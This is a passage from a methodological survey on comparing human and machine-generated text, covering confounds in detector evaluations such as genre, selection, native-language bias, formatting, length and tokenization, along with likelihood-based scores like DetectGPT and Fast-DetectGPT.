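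### Genre and reading difficulty

Doughman and colleagues tested whether detectors still work on texts from sources they weren't trained on. One detector, LR-GLTR, is a logistic regression on how probable each word is under a language model. They trained it on scientific abstracts from a preprint archive, some written by humans and some generated by ChatGPT and GPT-3.5. Its macro-F1 was 0.95 on similar abstracts, 0.60 on student essays and 0.53 on abstracts from a different dataset.

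A detector based on the neural model RoBERTa fell from 0.99 to 0.33 on the other dataset's abstracts. On a balanced test set, giving every text the same label would also score 0.33. Genre can't fully explain either drop, because both datasets consist of scientific abstracts. The second dataset includes text from a different generator, and an analysis found that punctuation and whitespace were among the features that most influenced RoBERTa's decisions.

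The same study sorted texts by reading difficulty, using a formula based on sentence and word length. On student essays, LR-GLTR detected most generated text that was very hard to read, but missed more of it as the text became easier. It did poorly on human essays at every level. In another test, as sentences grew longer, its performance dropped to zero on human texts and became nearly perfect on generated ones. Such a detector may be classifying text as machine-generated because its sentences are long.

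These results should be read with some caution, because the F1 for a class depends on how many human and generated texts fall into each band, and one band contained no human texts. The generators and detectors are also old. Even so, an evaluator who compares easy human essays with difficult generated ones can't assume that a detector works equally well on both.

### Upvoted posts and the best of several drafts

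Even when source, genre and task match, samples can differ because someone chose which texts to keep. Forum datasets often contain only posts with many upvotes, and magazines publish only the submissions their editors accept. A developer may also request several answers from a model and keep the best.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 random texts scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 scores 1.77 above it, and the top tenth of a large collection averages 1.75 above it. These figures assume the texts were chosen by the same score the evaluator compares. If they were chosen by another measure, such as votes, the shift in the average score is multiplied by the correlation between that measure and the score.

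Suppose a judge's ratings of human and generated answers both average 6, with a standard deviation of 1. The human sample is the top tenth by upvotes, which correlate at 0.3 with the judge's ratings, so it averages about 6.5. The generated sample contains the answer the same judge rates highest out of every four, so it averages about 7.0. The generated sample therefore averages half a point higher, although human and generated answers were equally good on average before selection.

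Rules for discarding faulty texts can have the same effect. Kirichenko at first planned to regenerate any answer shorter than 480 words, then noticed that the rule mostly affected answers to the avoidance brief. Replacing them would have changed the result of the main comparison, so the final rule was to regenerate only answers under 50 words and to keep refusals. The human texts still had to be at least 700 words long, so the two samples had different inclusion rules.

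Cleaning the human sample with a detector is another mistake. Removing every text the detector flags makes its false positive rate on the remaining texts zero by construction, and a similar detector will also appear more accurate than it is.

Whether to undo the selection depends on the question. If a company always publishes the best of four drafts, an evaluator studying the company's process should use the selected drafts, but they don't show what the model typically writes. For a claim about typical writing, the evaluator should take the first output for each task and a random sample of the human texts, and record everything discarded.

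### Native and non-native writers

The choice of human writers can matter as much as the choice of texts. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as machine-generated, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023), and almost none of the American ones.

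The two groups differed in more than native language. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and the American ones from a dataset for automated essay scoring, and the writers had different tasks and probably different ages. A second experiment is more informative because it changed the essays themselves. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT made the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more native-like, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays made the detectors flag more of them.

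This supports the explanation that the detectors reacted to simple, predictable wording. It also means that the essays became less likely to be flagged after a machine had edited them. But the result applies to the detectors available in early 2023, and later studies with larger samples have more mixed results. The vendor Turnitin reported that its own detector showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

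Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2026) report the largest audit of detectors on student writing in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*. They ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English-language learners. They used regression to estimate the effect of learner status, controlling for gender, race, economic status, essay length and perplexity.

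Ten detectors were significantly more likely to flag learners' essays, two were significantly less likely, and four showed no significant difference. Stowe and colleagues call an effect meaningful only if it is significant and accounts for at least 5% of what their regression explains. The effect of learner status met that standard for four detectors. Two of those four were worse than guessing at separating human from generated essays, with AUROCs of 0.477 and 0.262. Desklib, the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.994, had an average score difference of only 0.001 between learners and other students.

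If detectors flag learners for their predictable wording, perplexity is a mediator, and controlling for it may have hidden part of the effect. The unadjusted differences don't have this problem, and they were also below 0.05 for 13 of the 16 detectors. The other three detectors had differences of 0.135 to 0.180, and all three gave learners' essays the higher scores.

There was a larger difference among the learners. Seven detectors were significantly more likely to flag essays by non-White learners than the rest of the essays, but only one was significantly more likely to flag essays by White learners. Some of that contrast may come from sample size, since there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners. Learner status also overlaps with source, because one of the three collections the researchers combined contains only learners' essays.

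Li and Wan (2025) controlled the task more closely in *Who Writes What*. They used essays by 2,569 writers, mostly Asian learners of English, who all answered the same two questions about banning smoking in restaurants and about part-time jobs. Twelve models then wrote essays on the same questions while imitating each writer's background. Language proficiency significantly affected the accuracy of all ten detectors, and language environment, which includes whether the writer is a native speaker, affected nine of them.

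After adjustment for other attributes, the detector Binoculars was 94.8% accurate for people learning English as a foreign language and 89.8% accurate for native speakers, the opposite of what the 2023 study would suggest. About 92% of the texts in each group are generated, so the lower accuracy for native speakers may come mainly from missed machine imitations of their writing, rather than from human texts wrongly flagged as generated. Only 73 of the writers were native speakers, and they form a separate category in both the proficiency and the language-environment variables, so the analysis can't separate the effects of the two for this group.

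Editing makes it possible to change the English without changing the writer. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, together with the versions that native-speaking editors had returned. They ran 13 detectors on both versions. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before language models could have written many of them, the false positive rates on the originals ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing moved them in different directions:

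| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing reduced false positives for MAGE but increased them for Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, whereas it would have been expected to reduce them for every detector if non-native wording were the main cause. The paper's tables give different sizes for these changes but the same direction. Park and colleagues judge the change in score large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors. One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing. The result applies to academic manuscripts, not to essays by beginners.

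The later studies don't support a general rule that detectors penalise non-native writers, but they do show that some detectors penalise some groups, and that the same edit can help a writer with one detector and hurt them with another. All three studies used publicly available detectors, so they don't establish whether commercial ones behave the same way. An evaluator needs to measure the particular detector's false positive rate on human texts from the same kind of writers as those in the claim.

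### Building a matched comparison

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. An evaluator can write one brief before either text exists and give it to both the human writers and the model. It should state the topic, audience, genre and length, what sources the author may consult, and whether anyone will edit the result. The human writers also need a time limit and a rule about AI tools. The evaluator should decide in advance how many drafts each author may produce and who chooses between them.

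Exams come close to this design. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) used two public questions from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, with 100 human essays per question and 200 from each of six models. Because the people and the models answered the same questions, a detector couldn't separate the groups by topic. Hao argues that fixed questions and supervised conditions make error rates easier to interpret than for text from the open web.

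Yang Jiang, a researcher at the testing organisation ETS, reports that detectors identified ChatGPT's GRE essays with close to 100% accuracy. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024) notes that accuracy depends on the context and on the human texts used for comparison, so this figure doesn't automatically apply to other writing. Unlike models, exam candidates write under time limits, so some of the difference may reflect hurried writing.

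If the texts already exist, the evaluator can match them instead, pairing each generated text with a human one of the same genre, date range and intended audience. With larger samples it is often simpler to stratify, which means comparing the scores within each genre and then averaging the differences:

stratified gap = Σ w_g · (average generated score in genre g − average human score in genre g)

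The weights w_g add up to 1 and should reflect the mix of genres that the claim is about. Suppose the human sample has 80 news reports and 20 short stories, while the generated sample has 20 reports and 80 stories. Human and generated texts both average 3.0 bits of surprisal per token in news and 3.5 in stories. The overall averages are then 3.1 for the human sample and 3.4 for the generated one, a gap of 0.3, but the stratified gap is zero.

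Stratifying works only for genres that both samples contain. In Kirichenko's collection, only the SEO pages qualify, and even there the human and generated texts come from different sources. A researcher can then either collect more text or limit the claim to the shared genres.

#### The source-only baseline

Before interpreting any scores, the evaluator should test how well a classifier trained only on the source identifier separates the two samples. A table of sources by authorship often makes the classifier unnecessary. If every source contains only human or only generated text, the source determines the label. The evaluator can repeat the test with genre, publication date or length.

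A high AUROC means that the variable could produce a score gap, but the scorer may not respond to it, so it may not have caused one. The evaluator can then look for sources that supply both human and machine-generated text, such as a website that records which articles its staff wrote and which they generated. Hiding the source's name from the scorer isn't enough, because vocabulary, house style and formatting can still reveal the source.

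#### Comparisons within the same origin

Negative controls show how large a score gap can get when human or machine authorship isn't the cause. For human text, the evaluator compares one website with another, or edited with unedited drafts, as Park and colleagues did. For generated text, the evaluator compares outputs from two briefs or two models. Each control should use the same scorer and sample sizes as the main comparison.

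Suppose texts from three human websites average 3.1, 3.3 and 3.6 bits of surprisal, and the generated texts average 3.0. The generated texts are about 0.33 below the human average, but two of the human websites differ by 0.5, so a change of website can produce a larger gap than the one between the human and generated texts. Randomly splitting the texts from a single website into two halves would measure only how large a gap chance produces.

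These controls need enough sources as well as enough texts. Kirichenko shuffled the human and generated labels between whole sources, which should give an AUROC of about 0.5 on average. But all the generated text came from four sources, and individual shuffles gave values from 0.001 to 0.998. Kirichenko concluded that the control couldn't work with this collection, even though it had more than a thousand generated documents.

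A control also can't reveal the effect of a trait that all the texts on one side share. If every human text dates from before 2022, comparing any number of human websites with each other won't show the effect of date. To test for that effect, the evaluator needs some recent human texts whose writing someone observed or recorded.

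## Removing differences in formatting and length

Samples that match in task, genre and writer can still differ in layout. Human texts may keep hard line breaks, double spaces or curly quotation marks from the website, PDF or typesetting file they came from, while the generated texts have none. Most readers would hardly notice these differences, but they change the scores from some scorers considerably.

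In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) looked for such differences in ten collections of English scientific texts from six public benchmarks for detectors. The collections contain abstracts, paper introductions and peer reviews. In every collection, the models wrote from a title or a prompt and did not rewrite a human text.

### A classifier that can't read the words

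Their first tool was a surface probe, a simple classifier that sees only superficial features of a text. It is a logistic regression on 27 numbers:

- four measures of size, such as the number of words and the average sentence length
- four measures of word shape and variety, such as the average word length
- ten punctuation rates
- four formatting rates, for line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes
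- five other rates, including those of digits and capital letters

None of these identifies a word, so the probe can't recognise a topic or a favourite phrase. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained and tested it separately on each collection, and its macro-F1 ranged from 0.833 to 0.997. They then normalised the formatting, which means they gave all texts the same plain layout, and ran the probe again. Seven of the ten collections show the pattern:

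| Collection | Macro-F1, 27 features | The same, after normalising | AUROC, four formatting features | AUROC, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.503 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.635 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.613 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.780 |
| IDMGSP, introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.777 |
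| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.596 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.669 |

Formatting almost completely separates human from generated text in the first three collections, whose human abstracts come from the preprint server arXiv. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source, with a median line length of 76 characters, just under the 80 columns traditional in plain-text files. The models' interfaces returned unwrapped text, with a median line length of about 480 characters. Every human abstract in M4 and SemEval-2024 also contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the generated ones. A program that labelled a SemEval-2024 abstract as human whenever it contained a double space would be right about 99% of the time.

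These three collections are not independent evidence, because each later one includes human texts from the one before. SemEval-2024 built on M4, and COLING-2025 extended SemEval-2024. COLING-2025 no longer has the double-space difference, but 90.6% of its human abstracts still contain a line break, compared with 26.3% of the generated ones.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in *MELD*, which paired passages from the source files of scientific papers with rewrites by language models. The density of line breaks was enough to tell the two apart in 93% of pairs. Randomly adding and removing line breaks in both texts reduced this to 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. It is less clear how much such cues matter elsewhere. According to Voznyuk and Grabovoy, the RAID team also found stray line breaks and numbered lists in its benchmark, but estimated that these had little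 effect on detection.

On GPABench2 and CHEAT, by contrast, the probe's high scores come mainly from average word length, which cleaning up the layout can't change. Formatting hardly separates the classes there, and normalising changes almost nothing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard the difference in word length as a real difference in style. A high score alone doesn't distinguish a processing mistake from a writing habit, so an evaluator should run the probe before and after normalising.

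### Changing the layout but not the words

A probe can show that formatting separates two samples, but the scorer under test may ignore formatting. To find out, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the layout of generated texts and scored them again. They call the altered versions format counterfactuals, and made them in four steps:

1. They measured a formatting profile for the human texts in each collection and another for the generated texts. A profile records the distribution of line lengths, how often a double space follows a sentence, and the rates of curly quotation marks and long dashes.
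2. They stripped each text by turning line breaks and runs of spaces into single spaces, and curly quotation marks and long dashes into plain ones.
3. They imposed one of the two profiles on the stripped text, for example by wrapping its lines at lengths drawn from the human distribution.
4. They deleted everything except letters and digits from the original and the altered version, and checked that the remaining characters were identical.

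The last step is easy to automate, but it would miss some harmful edits. For example, it would treat "now here" and "nowhere" as identical, and also "3.5" and "35". An evaluator who writes a new clean-up script should also read some of its output.

Applying the human profile to a generated text might change its score simply because the detector is unstable under any edit. Applying the machine profile serves as a placebo edit, which strips and re-wraps the text in the same way but leaves it formatted like other generated texts. Only the score change beyond what the placebo causes counts as reliance on human-looking formatting.

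Let h(x) be text x with the human profile and m(x) the same text with the machine profile. G is the set of generated texts, and T is the subset of G that the detector originally labelled correctly. The first measure is the net share of correct decisions that the human profile reverses:

R = (1/|T|) · Σ over x in T of ( 1[h(x) is labelled human] − 1[m(x) is labelled human] )

Each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The second measure uses the detector's score s, which runs from 0 for human to 1 for machine, and averages over all the generated texts:

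Δ = (1/|G|) · Σ over x in G of ( [s(x) − s(h(x))] − [s(x) − s(m(x))] )

The original score s(x) cancels, so Δ is simply the average of s(m(x)) − s(h(x)).

R can exaggerate a detector's reliance on formatting because T is not a random sample. If a weak detector catches few generated texts, they may be the ones whose layout already looked most machine-like, which the human profile changes the most. The cut-off can also inflate R. Suppose a detector correctly labels four generated texts with scores of 0.55, 0.55, 0.9 and 0.9, and the human profile lowers every score by 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, R is 50% although Δ is only 0.1. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore use Δ as their main measure. Because Δ is also small when a detector gives most generated texts scores near zero, which can't fall much further, they also report how many generated texts each detector originally caught.

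### Results for three public detectors

They applied the test to three detectors that anyone can download. One was released with HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. OpenAI built another to recognise the output of GPT-2. The third, RADAR, was trained to detect generated text alongside a paraphrasing model trained to evade it. Each detector scored four versions of 500 human and 500 generated texts from each collection.

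| Collection | HC3 detector: R | Δ | OpenAI detector: R | Δ | RADAR: R | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv | 45.3% | +0.200 | 34.3% | +0.137 | 17.7% | −0.006 |
| M4, arXiv | 57.9% | +0.267 | 23.0% | +0.121 | 5.4% | −0.019 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv | 42.3% | +0.207 | 34.7% | +0.138 | 11.5% | +0.013 |
| IDMGSP | −33.9% | −0.171 | −0.5% | −0.005 | 3.5% | +0.046 |
| CHEAT | −1.6% | −0.010 | 0.4% | 0.000 | 0.0% | +0.001 |

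After subtracting the placebo's effect, human-style formatting reversed 42% to 58% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions on the arXiv abstracts. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27% for these reversals, but that range matches the average score shift.) On M4, the detector had caught only 183 of the 500 generated abstracts, so the net reversals amount to about 106 abstracts, or 21% of the 500.

RADAR shows why the two measures should be used together. On SemEval-2024 it lost about 20 of its 113 correct decisions, yet its average score hardly moved. This could happen if some scores dropped slightly and crossed the cut-off, or if larger drops were offset by rises in other texts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that RADAR doesn't rely on this formatting, which fits the average score, although some decisions changed.

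IDMGSP provides the best evidence that the HC3 detector responds to the line breaks themselves. The cue is reversed there, since 24% of the generated introductions contain line breaks and none of the human ones do. If selecting easy texts had produced the arXiv results, R should have been positive on IDMGSP too. Instead, the machine profile reversed 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions and the human profile only 7.9%. The score shift, which doesn't depend on that selection, was also negative (95% confidence interval −0.206 to −0.138). On CHEAT, where the two classes have the same formatting, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

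The effect was also one-sided. Hard line breaks made the HC3 and OpenAI detectors more likely to classify a text as human, but removing them did not make a human text register as generated. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave correctly labelled human texts the machine profile, at most 2% of any detector's decisions changed. If only the human texts in a comparison have hard line breaks, the gap between average scores will probably be too wide.

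### Newer detectors and other kinds of formatting

OpenAI released its detector in 2019, and the other two detectors date from 2023, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current tools. Li and colleagues ran a related test with newer detectors. They put 400 pairs of human passages and AI rewrites into eight formats, such as plain text, headings, bullet lists and tables, and compared the change in score from rewriting a passage with AI to the change from reformatting it.

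Reformatting changed ModernBERT-Detect's score by a median of 1.87 points, more than the 1.64 points from a model's rewriting. The detector otherwise performed well, catching 95.5% of the texts from four recent chat models at a false positive rate of 1% in another test by Li and colleagues. But with a cut-off chosen to flag 1% of human passages, it flagged 7.7% of them in the worst of the eight formats. Normalising reduced that to 0.8%. The team's own detector, MELD, had seen reformatted copies during training, and its score changed by 10.27 points for rewriting and 0.32 for reformatting.

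Formatting caused human text to be misclassified as machine-generated in the test by Li and colleagues but not in the earlier test by Voznyuk and Grabovoy, so a scorer that passes one formatting test can fail another. The results likely differ because Li and colleagues added headings, lists and tables, while the earlier test changed only spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and dashes.

Commercial detectors may have the same weakness. In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), removing four subheadings from a translation by GPT lowered Pangram's "AI" score from 50% to 32%. Reordering the paragraphs of another generated text lowered its score from 89% to 65% in one arrangement and 79% in another. However, three generated abstracts stayed at 100% despite changes to their syntax, punctuation and sentence length. These exploratory trials covered only a few texts, so they show that layout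 can affect a current commercial detector's score but not how often it does.

An edit can also affect human and generated texts differently. *CrisisFake* (2026) compares human and generated texts on disasters before and after edits that leave their origin unchanged. Under one version of the detector Fast-DetectGPT, which gives higher scores to more machine-like text, the edits lowered the average score of the generated texts from −3.449 to −3.931 but raised that of the human texts from −3.791 to −3.736. The generated texts began 0.34 above the human ones on average and ended 0.20 below them. With the detector Binoculars, the averages hardly moved. An evaluator who tests an edit only on generated text would miss its effect on human text.

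### Whether the scorer can see a line break

A language model receives text as tokens, so a line break can affect its score only if the tokenizer preserves it. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained two language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, as detectors on each collection and compared them. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces, but DeBERTa-v3's SentencePiece tokenizer discards them, so the original and normalised versions of a text produce the same tokens.

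On the three arXiv collections, RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.995 to 0.997 and DeBERTa 0.687 to 0.773. After normalising removed the formatting cue, the surface probe scored 0.729 to 0.752 on the same collections, about as well as DeBERTa. RoBERTa's higher benchmark scores may not mean that it is much better at recognising generated prose.

On the arXiv collections, the surface probe beat DeBERTa, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT in the paper's first comparison, where the best score was 0.868. RoBERTa, whose input included the line breaks, did as well as the probe or better, so the abstract's claim that the probe beat every detector tested on these collections holds only for the first comparison.

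Tokenizers built with the same library can treat whitespace differently. According to SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule*, the default setting cleans up spaces, the "identity" setting changes nothing, and the model file stores whichever rule the developer chose. Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, from the documentation of another widely used tokenizer library, describes similar optional steps that clean up whitespace before tokenising. The evaluator can check a tokenizer by running it on the same sentence twice, once with a line break in the middle and once with a space there instead. If the token sequences match, that difference can't affect the scores from that model.

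### What normalising gains and loses

Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa on each of the ten collections, with and without normalising the texts first, and tested each detector on all ten. Detectors trained on unnormalised arXiv abstracts averaged 0.333 on four benchmarks that lack the line-break cue, no better than giving every text the same label. Normalising raised the average to 0.652, which is still weak.

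The gain across all ten collections was much smaller:

| RoBERTa, average macro-F1 | Original formatting | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in training | 0.981 | 0.907 |
| Other collections | 0.662 | 0.692 |
| Difference | 0.320 | 0.216 |

The difference shrank by about 0.10, but only 0.03 of that came from better results on other collections. The rest came from lower scores on the training collection, mostly on the arXiv abstracts, where the detector could no longer count line breaks. That drop is welcome if the benchmark is meant to measure recognition of machine writing, because the higher score was misleading. Scores barely changed on collections without a formatting difference, such as CHEAT, where the score went from 0.958 to 0.964.

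Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried keeping the original formatting and giving less weight to training texts that the surface probe could classify. This worked worse than normalising. The probe was so accurate on the arXiv abstracts that almost every text received a weight near zero, which left the detector with little to learn from.

Evaluators who can't change a scorer's training can still normalise the texts they give it. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) reports that added whitespace was one of the two edits that most weakened its likelihood-based test, and that a simple clean-up step removes the extra whitespace.

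Normalising can also remove differences that matter. The 76-character lines reflect a file format, but *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that GPT-4o put double line breaks in almost every text it wrote for the COLING-2025 data, which is a feature of the model's own writing. Many human texts in the same data had spaces before commas, probably because of careless processing. A comparison of prose should exclude both the line breaks and the stray spaces, but a comparison of complete documents as readers see them should keep the paragraph breaks and repair the commas. In that comparison, a language-model judge may favour markdown for its own sake.

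Poems, code and tables lose part of their meaning when a script joins their lines. If the script also joins a heading to the next paragraph, as in "Results We found that", the join may be hard for a likelihood scorer to predict, which would make the group with more headings look less predictable. It is better to remove headings from both samples or keep them on separate lines in both.

### Short texts and early tokens

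The simplest effect of length is on noise, because the score of a short text averages fewer tokens. If surprisals varied independently with a standard deviation of 3 bits, the standard error of a text's mean would be about 0.42 bits for 50 tokens, 0.21 for 200 and 0.11 for 800. The true errors are probably larger, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so each new token adds less information than an independent one would. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) found this similarity in English essays and news as well as in Chinese text.

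Noise alone doesn't change a group's average score, but it can push more texts past a cut-off. With a cut-off meant to flag 1% of human texts, MELD flagged 1.6% of the human texts in its validation set and 5.5% of those with at most 192 words. If one group writes shorter texts than another, a single cut-off can give the two groups different false positive rates even if their style is the same.

The start of a text is a separate problem, because the scoring model has little context there. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* reports that token scores fluctuate strongly at the beginning and then settle. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) also finds early scores less reliable. It derives a limit on how far the scores of adjacent tokens can differ, and this limit is loosest at the start.

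Length also shifts the mean if early tokens are harder to predict on average. Suppose the first 20 tokens of every text average 6 bits of surprisal and all later ones average 3. A 50-token text then averages 4.2 bits and a 500-token text about 3.1. Short human posts would look less predictable than long generated answers, even though people and models wrote equally predictable text at every position.

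### Texts longer than the scorer's limit

Many scorers process only a fixed number of tokens and drop the rest, often without a warning. Voznyuk and Grabovoy scored at most 512 tokens per text in their formatting test. In M4, the median human-written peer review has 2,173 words and the median generated one has 1,026. Since a word takes at least one token, the detectors scored less than a quarter of the median human review and less than half of the median generated one.

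Truncating the texts did little harm in the experiment, which compared each text with a reformatted copy of itself. It matters more when an evaluator compares human reviews with generated ones. If reviews begin with a summary of the paper and criticize it later, truncation may leave only the summary in the human reviews but both parts in the generated ones. The evaluator can avoid this by splitting long texts into passages and scoring every passage, then averaging the passage scores within each text before comparing the groups so that longer texts don't count more.

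### Four ways to equalise length

The cleanest way to match lengths is to set a length in the shared brief. Models don't follow length instructions exactly, and existing human texts were written without them, so evaluators often need a second step.

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) paired each human answer with a generated answer within 20% of its word count, which avoids truncating any of the selected texts. But all the generated answers could still be up to 20% longer than the human ones, so the evaluator should also compare the average lengths. If models usually write longer answers than people, the pairs will also over-represent unusually long human answers and unusually short generated ones.

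*Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), which introduces a Korean benchmark, instead samples texts with probabilities that give the classes similar length distributions. It also adjusts punctuation to match the human texts. The sampling leaves the classes with different sizes, which affects any measure that depends on their proportions, such as F1 for the generated class.

The strictest method is to trim each pair to the same length. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, combined trimming with the other controls. For most datasets, they discarded human documents under 200 words, asked the models for about 150 words, and limited the output to between 150 and 200 tokens. They then tokenized both texts in each pair, cut the longer one to the length of the shorter, and converted the tokens back into text. This gave 500 pairs for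 most datasets but only 143 for SQuAD, a collection based on Wikipedia passages, because so few of its documents were long enough.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with shorter texts of equal length, every detector they tested did worse.

Trimming two texts to the same length may remove the ending of one but not the other. On a dataset of questions and explanations, the trimmed texts averaged 170 to 183 tokens, depending on the model, although the generation limit was 200. Many of the generated explanations had therefore probably reached their natural end, while the human ones, cut from originals of at least 150 words, more often stopped in the middle. A scorer sensitive to concluding sentences could distinguish the two despite their equal length. Cutting both texts at the last complete sentence would prevent broken sentences but wouldn't restore a missing conclusion.

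Whether two texts are equal in length also depends on the tokenizer used to count them. Wang and colleagues used the tokenizer of the model that wrote the text, but in their main experiments a different model did the scoring. The scoring model's tokenizer may divide the two texts into slightly different numbers of tokens, so counting with that tokenizer is more precise for a likelihood score.

Trimming texts to the same length works for questions about style or predictability, where the first 200 tokens can represent the writing. When complete answers are being rated, trimming can make an essay worse by removing its conclusion, so the evaluator should instead set the length in advance or report the lengths with the ratings, especially since judges often prefer longer answers.

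### Preparing the texts in order

The order of the steps matters. For example, trimming before normalising may leave the human texts with fewer words, because extra spaces and line breaks can use up tokens.

1. Save an untouched copy of every text and remove duplicates. M4's arXiv collection contains about 3,000 human abstracts stored five times each, so its 15,000 human texts hold much less information than their number suggests.
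2. Decide which formatting belongs to the question, and write the decision down before seeing any scores.
3. Repair damage from file conversion, such as page numbers in the middle of sentences and words that a hyphen splits across two lines.
4. Run one normalising script on both samples, even if only one of them seems to need it. Check that the letters and digits are unchanged, except where step 3 deliberately removed something, and read some texts from each sample.
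5. Run a surface probe on the original and the normalised texts, next to the source-only baseline. If the probe still separates the normalised samples, look at which features it uses. A leftover difference in quotation marks calls for more cleaning, while a difference in word length may be part of the writing.
6. Check what the scorer's tokenizer does with line breaks and how many tokens the scorer accepts.
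7. Equalise length if the question calls for it, and record how many texts this removes or cuts.
8. Take some texts from both samples, impose the human and the machine formatting profile on each, and score both versions. If the layout alone changes the average score by 0.2 and the gap between the original samples is 0.25, formatting could account for most of that gap.
9. Score the original and the prepared texts, and report both results.

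## Scoring with likelihoods

Evaluators who score texts by likelihood usually assume that generated text is more predictable to a language model than human text. *Log-Likelihood, Simpson's Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the likelihood hypothesis. It often holds, for two reasons. One is restrictive sampling, such as top-k, top-p or a low temperature (a setting that makes improbable tokens rarer). The other is instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Tuned models tend to be overconfident, meaning they produce their most probable tokens too often, and other models usually rate the same tokens as likely.

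*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) documents an extreme case. Tuned models that were supposed to give varied answers kept giving the same one, despite changes to the temperature, top-p and prompt. Base models had the problem to a lesser degree.

The hypothesis can fail without restrictive sampling or tuning. Kempton and colleagues report that three well-known likelihood detectors had AUROCs well below 0.5 on text sampled from the full distribution of base models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. So the detectors usually ranked that text as more human-like than the human text.

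### From log-likelihood to Binoculars

Let x₁ … x_N be the tokens of a text, cᵢ the tokens before xᵢ, and s(v | cᵢ) the probability that the scoring model gives token v at that point. The text's total log-likelihood is

L = Σ log s(xᵢ | cᵢ)

The mean log-likelihood is L/N. Mean log-rank uses each token's position in the model's list of candidates instead of its probability:

(1/N) · Σ log r(xᵢ | cᵢ)

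The rank r is 1 for the most probable token, 2 for the next, and so on, so a text made only of top-ranked tokens has a mean log-rank of 0. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared log-likelihood with log-rank on news articles and five models' continuations of them. The average AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.87, respectively.

Both scores depend heavily on the subject, because the next word of a poem is harder to predict than the next word of a chemistry textbook, whoever wrote them. Researchers in 2023 and 2024 tried to correct for this by comparing each text with alternatives to it.

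DetectGPT compares a text with slightly rewritten copies. The program blanks out random two-word spans until it has removed 15% of the words, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. After 100 such rewrites, the score is

d(x) = log s(x) − average of log s(rewrite)

A model's own output tends to lie near a local maximum of the model's log-likelihood, so most rewrites lower it. A human text is more often on a slope, where some rewrites raise the log-likelihood and others lower it. Mitchell and colleagues call d a curvature measure because they show that it approximates how sharply the log-likelihood curves downwards around the text. In practice they also divide d by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-likelihoods. DetectGPT's average AUROC on the news texts was 0.97.

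Scoring 100 rewrites is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, leave the text as it is and consider which other tokens could have appeared at each position. Let a(v | cᵢ) be the probability of token v under a model that supplies these alternatives. The expected log-likelihood of the alternatives is

μ = Σᵢ Σᵥ a(v | cᵢ) · log s(v | cᵢ)

and the Fast-DetectGPT score is

F = (L − μ) / σ

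where σ is the standard deviation of the alternatives' total log-likelihood. If one model plays both roles, −μ is the model's total entropy, a measure of how uncertain it was. In Bao and colleagues' tests, F was typically about 3 for generated passages and close to 0 for human ones, and the method ran 340 times faster than DetectGPT.

F also depends on length. L − μ grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but σ grows only with its square root. A generated text four times as long, with the same pattern of token choices, therefore gets a score twice as high.

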